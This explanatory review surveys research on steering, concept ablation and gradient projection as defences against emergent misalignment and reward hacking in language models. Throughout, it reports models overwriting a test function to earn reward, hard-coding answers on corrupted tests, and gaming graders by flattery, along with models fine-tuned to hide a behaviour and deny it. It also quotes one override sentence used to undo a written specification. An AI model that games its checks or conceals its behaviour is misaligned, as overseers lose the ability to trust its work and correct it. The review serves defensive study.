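# Steering and gradient projection as defences against learned misbehaviour: what the evidence shows and where they fail

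## How a direction can be used to suppress a behaviour

Steering and gradient projection control a language model by acting on its internal computations instead of its prompts or training data. Both rest on the assumption that a behaviour, such as malice or cheating on tests, corresponds to a direction in one of the large vector spaces in which the model computes. Steering shifts the model's internal state along that direction while the model runs. Gradient projection removes part of each training update so that the model learns less along that direction. Researchers have tried both as defences against learned misbehaviour, which is unwanted behaviour that a model acquires through training and not from a prompt.

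### Emergent misalignment and reward hacking

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on narrow bad data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and got malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it without code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its answer began with "Rob a bank" and included Ponzi schemes and counterfeiting. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as emergent only if both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the domain of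 the training data, so more bad advice about cars would not count. A loss of capability alone does not count either.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns its score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Steering RL Training* introduced such a flaw on purpose. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming puzzles and scored each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which the model's own code could overwrite. The prompt mentioned only the function's name. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked about 79 per cent of the time, often with a replacement function that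 checked nothing. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a medical chat environment in which the same model can raise its score by flattery.

Emergent misalignment and reward hacking make different demands on a defence. In emergent misalignment, the bad examples are in the data from the first step, whereas in reward hacking the model discovers the behaviour partway through training. Anyone who wants a direction for reward hacking beforehand therefore has to extract it from a model that hardly ever reward hacks.

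### Activations, gradients and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. In a transformer, the standard architecture, this vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values for a given text are activations. The model's weights determine what each layer computes. Unlike activations, they stay the same from one text to the next and change only in training.

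Since the layers pass information by adding to a shared vector, an experimenter can add to it as well. If $h$ is an activation and $v$ is a direction, meaning a vector of length one, then their dot product $v \cdot h$, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the component of $h$ along $v$. The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

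Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on some examples. For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation shows whether more or less of a trait in the residual stream would lower the loss.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, often billions of them. Many experimenters instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. They freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-64 adapters to give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an "evil"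 persona and to study defences against it.

### Where the direction comes from

The simplest recipe is a difference of means. Grant and colleagues follow a version by Chen and colleagues: an instructed model writes answers in an evil character and answers of the opposite kind, a second model filters out those that miss the brief, and the model under study reads both sets. The trait vector is the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second,

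$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{anti-trait}},$$

which one then scales to length one if only the direction matters.

A vector computed by contrasting two sets of passages also captures whatever else differs between them. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found this problem in coding transcripts from Qwen3.5-27B. They contrasted passages in which the model decided to hack with the rest of the same transcript, and did the same for passages in which it declined to hack. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both kinds of decision come late, just before the model acts. They subtracted one vector from the other to cancel the shared part, but the final direction kept some trace of timing, and steering against hacking also pushed the model towards finishing and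 submitting its work.

Principal component analysis finds the axes along which a collection of vectors varies most, without needing labelled pairs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each. The leading axis ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the model's default assistant persona near the evaluators and consultants. They then built an "Assistant Axis" by difference of means, and its cosine with the leading axis exceeded 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Principal component analysis doesn't identify what each axis represents, so somebody has to look at examples and decide which axis, if any, stands for the unwanted behaviour.

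A sparse autoencoder produces many more candidates. It is a separate network that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a very large learned dictionary. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, compared the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Because a rise alone does not show that a feature causes misalignment, they steered with each candidate and found ten that induced misalignment in the original model and reduced it in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models, where steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

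One can also look for directions in the weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, subtract a weight matrix at the start of training from the same matrix at step $t$ and apply singular value decomposition to the difference:

$$\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term takes the component of the input along $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and produces an output along $u_i$. The terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ account for most of the change. Deng and colleagues take their directions from a short training run on clean data, so these directions represent learning they want to keep.

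### Four operations

The idea of controlling a language model by editing its activations goes back chiefly to Turner and colleagues, who described activation addition in 2023, and to Zou and colleagues, who set out a wider programme of "representation engineering" the same year. With $p = v \cdot h$ for the component of an activation along the direction and $g$ for a gradient, the operations are:

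| Operation | Formula | Component along $v$ afterwards | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $h \leftarrow h + s\,v$ | $p + s$ | Use, or fine-tuning |
| Ablation | $h \leftarrow h - p\,v$ | $0$ | Use, or fine-tuning |
| Capping | $h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\, p-\tau)\,v$ | $\min(p, \tau)$ | Use |
| Gradient projection | $g \leftarrow g - (v \cdot g)\,v$ | $0$ | Training only |

Suppose $v$ represents a bad trait and two tokens have components 2 and −1 along it. Addition with $s = -3$ gives −1 and −4, shifting both tokens by the same amount even though the second showed no sign of the trait. Capping at $\tau = 0.5$ gives 0.5 and −1, which leaves the second token unchanged. Ablation gives 0 and 0, which moves the second token *towards* the trait. A component of zero has no special meaning in the residual stream, and a vector without its component along $v$ may be unlike anything the later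 layers normally receive. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

When the model is in use, the sign of $s$ is chosen so that steering subtracts the bad trait's vector. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Concept ablation fine-tuning applies ablation during training, so that neither activations nor gradients have a component along the ablated direction.

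Capping changes activations the least of the three methods, but it requires choosing a threshold. Lu and colleagues' axis points towards good behaviour, so they reversed the formula above, setting a minimum and raising activations that fell below it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-32B, thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages.

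All of this extends to several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of $h$ inside the subspace they span, and subtracting it from $h$ ablates them all. *HARVE* (2026) applies the same formula to weights. It joins the directions of several kinds of hacking and removes them from the final layer of a reward model, the network that assigns scores, in one edit without further training.

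Developers can either remove the part of a gradient that lies inside the subspace, $g \leftarrow g - UU^{\top}g$, or keep only that part, $g \leftarrow UU^{\top}g$. Deng and colleagues keep it and give more weight to directions with larger singular values. If the subspace is incomplete, removal lets through every bad direction that was not identified, while keeping only the inside part blocks every good direction that was missed. Gradient routing avoids this choice by sending the updates from chosen data to a part of the network that developers can delete later.

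### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights, the proposed update is $(2, 1)$, and the estimated bad direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The update's component along $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so projection subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$.

Suppose progress on the real task lies along $(1, 0)$. The update would have moved the model 2 units in that direction but now moves it 0.8. The model gains less capability because the useful direction and the estimated bad one are not perpendicular.

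Suppose also that the estimate is slightly off and the true bad direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The original update pushed $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$ along it, and the projected one pushes $0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.28$. About 13 per cent of the push remains, although the estimate has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction. Coverage is the share of a behaviour's forms and causes that a direction captures, and here it is incomplete. If every step were like this one, eight protected steps would teach the model about as much of the bad behaviour as one unprotected step. Real gradients change during training, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a projection can delay a behaviour without preventing it.

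A better estimate would also have reduced learning of the task. Projecting out the true direction leaves $(0.24, -0.32)$, which lowers useful progress to 0.24. The task and the misbehaviour overlap heavily in this example, so the more closely the estimate matches the misbehaviour direction, the less the model learns of the task.

More generally, if an update lies along the true direction and the estimate has cosine $c$ with that direction, projecting out the estimate leaves a share $1 - c^2$ of the update's push along the true direction. That share is 8 per cent at a cosine of 0.96 and about half at 0.71, which is the lower bound Lu and colleagues give for the match between their two versions of the Assistant Axis at the middle layer. Yet they found the two versions about equally effective for steering, so the angle alone does not determine how well an intervention works. Outside toy examples,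 nobody has the true direction to compare with, so interventions have to be judged by their effect on behaviour.

### What a convincing test measures

The first thing to test is whether the target behaviour has been suppressed, and the result can depend on the prompts used. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code, judging by its answers to general questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples gave misaligned answers to such questions only 0.1 per cent of the time. When prompts resembled the insecure-code data, its misaligned answers were still rare, but more common than in a model that had not been trained on insecure code. Tests of a defence therefore need to include both general questions and prompts that resemble the training data.

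Behaviours that a defence does not target need to be measured separately. Domingues and colleagues score eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans, on 3,202 test items. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, they found fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate but very different rates of each kind of misbehaviour. A defence could therefore lower the overall rate by removing hostility while leaving deception unchanged. They also track coherence and capability, because a model that has become incoherent may look better or worse behaved than it is.

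The most informative check for lost capability uses tasks close to the ones that test for the misbehaviour. Meek and colleagues test for hacking on coding problems with corrupted tests, and also give the steered model the same problems with intact tests. The model solved 75 per cent of the intact problems without steering and 63 per cent under one of their steering settings. With 30 problems run twice, the 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap, so the drop could be real or noise. Grant and colleagues measure whether a defended model can still learn a harmless habit, writing in capitals, from the same data. At the strength they use for most comparisons, preventative steering blocks about half of this learning.

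Any large enough disturbance might hinder learning in general, so a placebo direction is needed to show whether a defence's benefit depends on the particular direction. Grant and colleagues replaced the "evil" vector with a random vector and with one for sycophancy, both scaled to the same length. The fine-tuned models still showed the trait at 98 and 95 per cent, respectively, of its level without the defence.

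Finally, one training run is not enough to judge a defence, especially in reinforcement learning. In most runs in *Steering RL Training*, either the defence held almost completely or hacking reached 40 to 60 per cent. One defence, a penalty from a monitor with 90 per cent accuracy, averaged 15 per cent hacking over three runs. Hacking broke out in one of them, so the average is probably not close to the rate in any single run.

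## Steering a model after it has learned the behaviour

Steering a finished model leaves its weights unchanged. It is easy to try, and the developer can switch it off at any time. Its value depends on how much of the misbehaviour the steering direction captures and how much steering changes the model's other behaviour.

### Coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Meek and colleagues steered the released version of Qwen3.5-27B, which hacks tests without extra training. Their tasks come from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests. Some test files require two different outputs for the same input, so the model can pass only by a trick, such as hard-coding the expected answers or writing a function that counts how many times the tests have called it.

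The researchers started with 103 transcripts, one per task, of which 42 end in a hack. The samples are small because a transcript can run to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens, and takes around three hours to produce on one high-end processor. They used 24 of the hacked transcripts to derive directions and 8 to choose the layer and other settings. The test set combined the tasks from the other 10 with 20 tasks on which the model had not hacked.

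All steering was at layer 35 of 64 and used directions from three sources. The simplest source is the difference of means between hacking and declining passages, described earlier.

The optimised vector comes from gradient descent. The model's weights stay frozen and training adjusts only the steering vector $v$, so that 108 sentences in which the model commits to a hack become less likely and a few honest replacements become more likely. One replacement reads "I should not reward hack. If this task is impossible, I should honestly submit." The objective is

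$$J(v) = \sum_{\text{hack}} \max(0, \mathcal{L}^- - \lambda)^2 + \sum_{\text{honest}} \max(0, \mathcal{L}^+ - \lambda)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^-$ is high when the steered model finds a hacking sentence likely and $\mathcal{L}^+$ is high when it finds an honest one unlikely. A sentence stops contributing once its loss falls below $\lambda$. Without that limit, training could push some examples into incoherence.

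To build the specification vector, Meek and colleagues put a page of "integrity principles" in the prompt and collected new transcripts. They averaged the activations over sentences that cite the principles and subtracted the average over the rest of the reasoning. They applied the vector by adding it to the activations or by using a floor, the reversed cap that Lu and colleagues used.

The figures are percentages of 60 runs with corrupted tests or, in the last column, with intact ones.

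| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved intact task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Difference of means, cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Difference of means, cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Difference of means, cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Difference of means, add −2 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Difference of means, add −6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Optimised vector, cap at −8 | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Optimised vector, add 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
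| Specification vector, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Specification vector, add 8 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Specification in the prompt, no steering | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Steering clearly reduces hacking here. The unsteered model's hack rate has a 90 per cent interval of 18 to 37 per cent, while zero hacks in 60 steered runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4 per cent. The sample is too small to rank the settings with hack rates of 3 per cent or less. The 82 per cent solve rate is weak evidence that steering improves the model's programming, because it is one of the two highest among 20 steering settings, its interval overlaps with the unsteered model's, and the same vector at a strength of 20 had a solve rate of 72 per cent.

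A run that never submits counts as neither hacked nor honest, so a rise in the honest-submission column may not come only from fewer hacks. If every hack had become an honest submission and nothing else had changed, the honest rate would have risen from 60 to 87 per cent. The optimised vector reached 92 per cent, so it probably also led the model to submit in runs that would otherwise have ended without a submission, as its training sentences tell it to do. This is desirable on an impossible task, but on a task that is merely hard it could make the model give up early, and only the solve rate would show this.

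The optimised vector, which has the best scores, is also hard to interpret. Meek and colleagues used a method that lists the words a direction most strongly promotes. It returned "trick" and "disguise" for the hacking end of the difference-of-means vector, but the words it returned for the optimised vectors were mostly digits, punctuation and unrelated words, which don't show what those vectors represent.

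### Addition against capping

Meek and colleagues found that the activations' component along the hacking direction is volatile before a hack, and that its peak over a stretch of tokens predicts the hack better than its average does. This is the case for capping the component, which cuts off the peaks, rather than steering by addition, which shifts the activations at every token.

To compare the size of the two interventions, they measured each shift against the model's normal variation. If an intervention moves an activation by $c_t$ along $v$, its size is

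$$|c_t|\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of unsteered activations. The same shift counts for more in a direction along which activations seldom vary. They averaged this over tokens, with zero for those the cap leaves alone, in five runs per setting, and they describe capping as the smaller disturbance.

How much a cap disturbs tokens depends on its threshold. A cap at 0 changes them little, but it left hacking at 10 per cent. With the difference-of-means vector, hacking fell to 3 per cent only when the cap was lowered to −8, which moves a token whose component is 0 by 8 units. Adding −2 also brought hacking to 3 per cent, and it moves the same token by 2 units. The cap at −8 therefore disturbs a token less than this addition only if the token's component is below −6. Capping shows no clear advantage over addition in hacking or solve rates in this experiment,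 and addition is simpler.

A cap also relies on a high reading along the direction being a sign of misbehaviour. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, found a case where it isn't. They fine-tuned Qwen agents on benign data, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two, and put them in a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. An agent trained on a mixture cheated in 45 per cent of its actions. The agent trained only on hacking examples cheated in 1.9 per cent, although a classifier applied to its activations gave it a higher average hacking score (0.97 against 0.89). Steering at every step reduced cheating in selected mixtures, while steering only when the score crossed a threshold worked less consistently. Wilhelm and Kao treat their steering as a way to test what the direction does, not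 as a complete mitigation.

The small loss of solved tasks may not be typical either. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from UC San Diego, subtracted a "cheating direction" from a coding model on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. Steering throughout each answer cut cheating from 7.8 to 1.0 per cent of tasks, but legitimate solutions fell from 23.3 to 13.5 per cent. Steering only while the model read the prompt reduced legitimate solutions by about as much and left cheating at 3.8 per cent. The thesis found that suppressing cheating required steering several layers at once, whereas Meek and colleagues needed only one. That may explain part of the difference in lost solutions, since steering each additional layer can disturb something useful.

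### The written specification as a rival

Putting the integrity principles in the prompt reduced hacking to 2 per cent with no loss in solved tasks. That result is as good as those from nearly every steering setting, and prompting needs no access to activations. The argument for steering must therefore be that it works where a prompt fails.

Meek and colleagues tested the prompt by adding one sentence to the user's message, telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply. This undid most of the specification's benefit. However, they did not test a steered model with the same sentence, so the experiment shows that the prompt is fragile but not that steering is more robust. They also expect a prompt to become less effective as the context grows or as software condenses it. That is plausible, but the specification remained effective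 in their own long coding runs.

### Transfer to tasks without code

If the vectors capture reward hacking in general, they should also work outside programming. Meek and colleagues tested them on 309 natural-language tasks from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless tasks that a model can game, and used 91 others to choose the steering strengths. Without steering, the model gamed 42 per cent of the 309 tasks, and 4 per cent of its answers were degenerate. The difference-of-means vector from the coding transcripts, applied at three to twelve times the strengths used on code, lowered gaming to 28 per cent and degenerate answers to 1 per cent. The optimised vector lowered gaming further, to 23 per cent, but raised degenerate answers to 11 per cent.

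A vector retrained for this test reduced gaming the most, to 6 per cent. Its replacement sentences reject hacking but leave out the advice to submit, because that advice makes no sense in these tasks. Again 11 per cent of answers were degenerate, and a slightly weaker setting gave 12 per cent gaming and 6 per cent degenerate answers. Some of what the vectors learn from code therefore carries over to these tasks, but the difference-of-means vector removed only a third of the hacking here, compared with nearly all of it on the coding tasks.

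Meek and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question truthfully. Across six plots, with a total of 120 stories per setting, the character lied in 33 per cent of the unsteered stories. Adding the hacking direction at strength 16 raised this to 56 per cent, while subtracting it at the same strength lowered it only to 27 per cent. In the plot about a job applicant with an inflated résumé, lying was more common with subtraction (90 per cent against 70), although with 20 stories per setting the difference could be due to chance. The direction is therefore related to dishonesty, but adding it induces lies more reliably than subtracting it prevents them.

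### Moving only the tokens on the wrong side

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) explicitly target honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 50 scenarios in which it has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. They used two system prompts, one with instructions to report truthfully and the other with instructions to deflect. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, to distinguish the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights give the honesty direction $v$, and its boundary gives a threshold $m$.

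Both of their selective methods leave a token alone if its component $p$ along $v$ is at or above $m$. Below that, they apply

$$h \leftarrow h + (s - p)\,v \qquad \text{(target method)}$$

$$h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha(m - p)\,v \qquad \text{(mirror method)}$$

The target method gives every token below the boundary the same component $s$. The mirror method moves a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$, the token ends up at the same distance on the other side.

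Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is 5, and three tokens have components −4, −0.1 and 3. The target method gives 5, 5 and 3. The mirror method with $\alpha = 1$ gives 4, 0.1 and 3. Adding 5 to every component gives 1, 4.9 and 8. The mirror method barely moves a token just below the boundary, which may have nothing to do with dishonesty, while the target method moves it all the way to 5.

In practice, Herbster and colleagues steered much more strongly than this. For honesty, they set $\alpha = 4$ in the mirror method, which moves a token from 1 unit below the boundary to 7 units above it. They put the target 36 standard deviations beyond the mean of the honest examples, but that standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do.

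The model's honesty score was 24 out of 100 under a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. Uniform addition raised the score from 24 to 75, the target method to 77 and the mirror method to 62. All three methods lowered coherence, which another model scored for fluency and grammar, from 94 to between 87 and 89. The two selective methods therefore preserved coherence no better than uniform addition in single honest answers.

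Their advantage appears in other measurements. The original Llama scored 82.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Honesty steering with the mirror method lowered the score by about 3 points, compared with about 13 for uniform addition and about 16 for the target method. In this model, ordinary text such as exam questions often falls near or below the honesty boundary, and the target method applies the full push to each such token. The mirror method lowers the score less for the reason the example suggests, but it also restores less honesty.

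When the task was to make a dismissive model compassionate, the two sets of activations overlapped far less and steering did less damage. The target method lost about 4 points on MMLU, the mirror method almost none, and uniform addition about 7. Over a ten-turn conversation with a distressed user, coherence declined under uniform addition, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. That share stayed stable under the mirror method and rose modestly under the target method. Testing only single answers would have missed most of this degradation. The capability benchmarks also don't measure refusals of harmful requests, which steering can affect.

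### Honesty recovers further than alignment does

The results so far come from a model under a bad prompt. To test whether the vector also works on learned misbehaviour, Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama on risky financial data until it became broadly misaligned, then steered it with the honesty vector from the original model. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure.

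| Model | Misaligned answers (%) | Mean alignment score | Honesty on MASK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial data | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuned, target method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned, mirror method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6 |

Steering raised honesty well above its original level, but it removed only 41 to 49 per cent of the misaligned answers and recovered about 29 per cent of the lost alignment score. On MASK, steering seems to raise honesty to a similar level wherever the model starts, rather than reverse the effect of fine-tuning. When Herbster and colleagues steered the original Llama in the same way, its honesty reached 81.2 and 75.5 per cent, close to the figures for the steered misaligned model.

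The most likely reason for the gap is that the honesty vector targets too narrow a range of misbehaviour. It comes from scenarios about admitting mistakes, but much emergent misalignment involves no lie. A model that recommends robbing a bank for quick money may be answering sincerely. Domingues and colleagues count deception as only one of eight kinds of misbehaviour, and there is no obvious reason for an honesty vector to reduce most of the others. Some of the drop in misaligned answers may not come from honesty, since the experiment has no placebo direction and steering at this strength also disturbs the model in other ways.

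Herbster and colleagues infer from the recovery on MASK that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. This evidence is indirect, because a vector can still work after a fair amount of rotation, as Lu and colleagues' two versions of the Assistant Axis suggest. A direct test would extract the direction again from the fine-tuned model and measure the angle between the old and new directions. For a developer, it matters more that a vector prepared on a trusted model was still useful after that model had become misaligned, at least in this one case.

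One might expect a better-matched direction to close the gap. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) derived one from the misalignment itself. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it 250 questions about unrelated images and kept the worst of three answers to each. Its average misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. Their steering vector was the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts, and they subtracted it with strength $\alpha$.

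At $\alpha = 1$ this subtraction cancels the average shift that fine-tuning produced at the chosen layer, but at $\alpha = 1.1$ the score was still about 55 at both layer 20 and layer 25. At $\alpha = 1.7$ it fell to 50.4 at layer 20 but rose to 69.1 at layer 25, where they suspect the steering made the answers less coherent. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated domain did better, with a score of 40.8.

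A poor match between honesty and misalignment can't fully explain incomplete repairs. Subtracting an average leaves in place whatever fine-tuning changed differently from one prompt to the next. The fine-tuned weights in later layers also still act after the subtraction, and can rebuild some of what it removed. Gulati and Raval report that ten principal components hold 60 to 70 per cent of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, and conclude that misalignment occupies a small subspace. But they computed this figure from the activations themselves, not from how they differ from the original model's, so it gives little evidence of how many directions a repair would need.

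### What stays in the weights

Benign fine-tuning has the advantage of changing the weights responsible for the misbehaviour, but a score of 40.8 is far from a cure. Such training can also leave misbehaviour that appears only under certain prompts, as *Conditional misalignment* found with insecure code. Steering leaves every learned weight unchanged, so it protects only while it is applied, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Later fine-tuning would start from the misaligned weights and could shift the activations for which the developer chose the vector and threshold.

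Running the steering continuously takes little extra compute. Herbster and colleagues measured no detectable slowdown when Llama generated one answer at a time. Setting it up takes more work because the best layer differs between models. It was layer 26 of 80 for honesty in Llama, and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. With a closed model, only the provider has the access needed to set up and run steering.

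Since the behaviour is still there, steering can also help to find it. AuditBench is a collection of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI agent has to discover what the behaviour is. The agent succeeded in 42 to 44 per cent of cases without steering, and in 83 to 91 per cent when Herbster and colleagues let it question the models under honesty steering. An auditor can accept more damage to a model's general ability than would be acceptable in deployment, and needs the steering to work only while questioning the model.

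## Removing concepts while a model is fine-tuned

Steering a finished model has to counteract weights that already produce the misbehaviour. Developers can instead intervene during fine-tuning, so that the weights never rely on the unwanted concept. If a model has to learn insecure code while its activations can't represent malice, it may learn little else besides the code. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on two multiple-choice tasks in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. The fuller version, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 and added tests of emergent misalignment.

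### Finding and removing the concept

Casademunt and colleagues designed concept ablation fine-tuning for cases when developers can't correct the training data, for instance because the model behaves well whenever they test it. The method therefore uses only the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, with no examples of the misbehaviour it is meant to prevent.

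The procedure starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which produces a model with the unwanted behaviour. The researchers collect activations from this model and from the original. To find candidate directions, they either apply principal component analysis to the differences between the two models' activations or rank the features of a sparse autoencoder by several criteria. They then read the passages with the highest and lowest values along each leading component, or the passages that most activate each leading feature. When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, some of the directions they judged unwanted responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets.

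They then fine-tune the original model again on the same data, projecting the chosen directions out of the activations in every training pass. The finished model runs without any intervention. The method requires two fine-tuning runs and, between them, the reading needed to choose the directions.

### What ablation does to learning

In matrix form, ablation replaces $h$ with $h' = Ph$, where $P = I - vv^{\top}$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $g'$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, the chain rule gives the gradient that reaches $h$:

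$$g = P^{\top}g' = Pg' = g' - (v \cdot g')\,v.$$

The gradient with respect to $h$ has component $v \cdot g' - v \cdot g' = 0$ along $v$, because $v$ has length one. Moving $h$ along $v$ leaves $h'$ unchanged, so it can't change the loss, and training gets no signal to move $h$ in that direction.

A weight matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream adds $Wx$ to $h$. Its gradient is $(Pg')\,x^{\top}$, so a step of plain gradient descent does not change the component of $Wx$ along $v$ for any input. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so its steps can have a component along $v$, even though such a component does nothing to lower the loss.

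The ablation also affects the gradient of any matrix $M$ that takes $h'$ directly as input. That gradient is $q\,h'^{\top}$, where $q$ is the gradient with respect to $M$'s output. Since $h'$ has no component along $v$, plain gradient descent doesn't change how $M$ responds to $v$. When the ablation ends and that component returns, $M$ responds to it as it did before fine-tuning.

By the same algebra, fine-tuning can still change the activations along every other direction at the ablated layer, including any that would produce the misbehaviour equally well. A later layer can write along $v$ again unless the researchers ablate $v$ there too. An earlier layer can also learn to write along $v$ if a layer between it and the ablation reads that content and writes it in another direction.

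### Three tasks with an unwanted solution

To study emergent misalignment, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on insecure code. They measured how vulnerable the models' code was and how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions. Directions from principal component analysis worked best, reducing misalignment 18-fold in Qwen and sixfold in Mistral. Their conference abstract reports a tenfold reduction with no loss of performance on the training distribution. The tenfold and 18-fold figures differ little in absolute terms if the starting rate was close to the 4.7 per cent that Betley and colleagues reported for this Qwen model. A tenfold reduction from that rate would leave about 0.5 per cent, and an 18-fold reduction about 0.3 per cent.

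Ablation might have worked only by making the model learn less. To check, Casademunt and colleagues trained other models on fewer insecure examples. When the two groups wrote equally vulnerable code, the models trained with ablation were much less misaligned.

In the gender task, the model chooses the pronoun that completes a sentence. Grammar determines the right answer, but in all the training data the right pronoun also matches the gender stereotype of a profession, so a model can fit the data perfectly by following the stereotype. The researchers then test it on sentences where the stereotype gives the wrong pronoun. The 2025 workshop paper, which used only sparse-autoencoder features, reports that ablation completely removed the model's reliance on gender.

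The double multiple-choice task presents two questions at once, each with its own answers, on topics such as sports, sentiment or grammar. The model should answer one question and ignore the other, but during training both lead to the same choice. In the workshop version, ablating features for the distracting topic succeeded in 10 of 16 settings. In the later version, accuracy on the reversed tests rose from near 0 to near 100 per cent in some cases across the two multiple-choice tasks, and sparse-autoencoder features again gave better results than principal components. The method failed in one case, where one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The researchers had trouble isolating features for such closely related grammatical concepts.

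Sports and sentiment questions have little in common, so removing one topic barely affects performance on the other. Misbehaviour that shares most of its internal representation with the intended task is more like the grammar pair, where removing one concept does more harm to the other.

### How much depends on human judgement

Casademunt and colleagues found that the directions they had chosen by reading reduced misalignment more than random directions or the top-ranked ones taken without reading. The comparison with top-ranked directions matters more in practice, because it means a developer can't skip the reading and ablate whatever changed most during fine-tuning. Language models can save time by doing some of the reading, but the researchers found that they chose directions less well than humans did.

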